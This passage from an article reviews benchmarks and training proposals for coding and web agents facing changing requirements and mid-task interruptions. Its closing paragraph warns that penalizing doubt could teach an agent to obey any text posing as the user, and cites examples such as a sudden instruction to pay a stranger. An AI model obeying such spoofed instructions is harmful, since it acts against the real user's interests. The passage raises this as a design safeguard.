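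*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (October 2026) tests 12 models, including models from the second half of that year, on programming tasks whose requirements change in stages. It checks the work after the first response at each stage and after up to two corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were the most reliable before any correction, by a measure that requires the work from every stage so far to pass. A first correction helped some models a lot, but a second usually added little. With both types of feedback available, all 12 models solved 14 of the 61 tasks, only some solved another 38, and none solved the remaining nine.

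Some of the strongest recent models still struggle with changing requirements, or at least with the tasks that include them. But these corrections come after the agent has responded, so they resemble DeskCraft's corrections, which its agents handled best, more than a message that arrives while the agent is working.

Training might help models handle interruptions, since most learn from examples in which the user's request stays the same until the answer is complete. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, further training with simulated interruptions. The model would be rewarded for a correct answer, with penalties for leaking its reasoning, panicking or doubting a valid update. Thinking Machines has trained a model to listen while it speaks, and Hooper and colleagues have trained small models to revise tool calls as a request unfolds. Both projects deal more with live conversation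 than with a change of plan an hour into a task.

InterruptBench suggests a way to produce suitable training data. Its 165 tasks come from WebArena's 812, and the other 647 are already used to train web agents. A developer could have a language model write a flawed request and a correction for each of those 647, as Zou and colleagues did for the test. The developer should also include messages the agent should question, such as a sudden instruction to pay a stranger or a correction that contradicts what the user said a minute earlier. Otherwise, a penalty for doubting updates could teach the model to obey any text presented as coming from the user.
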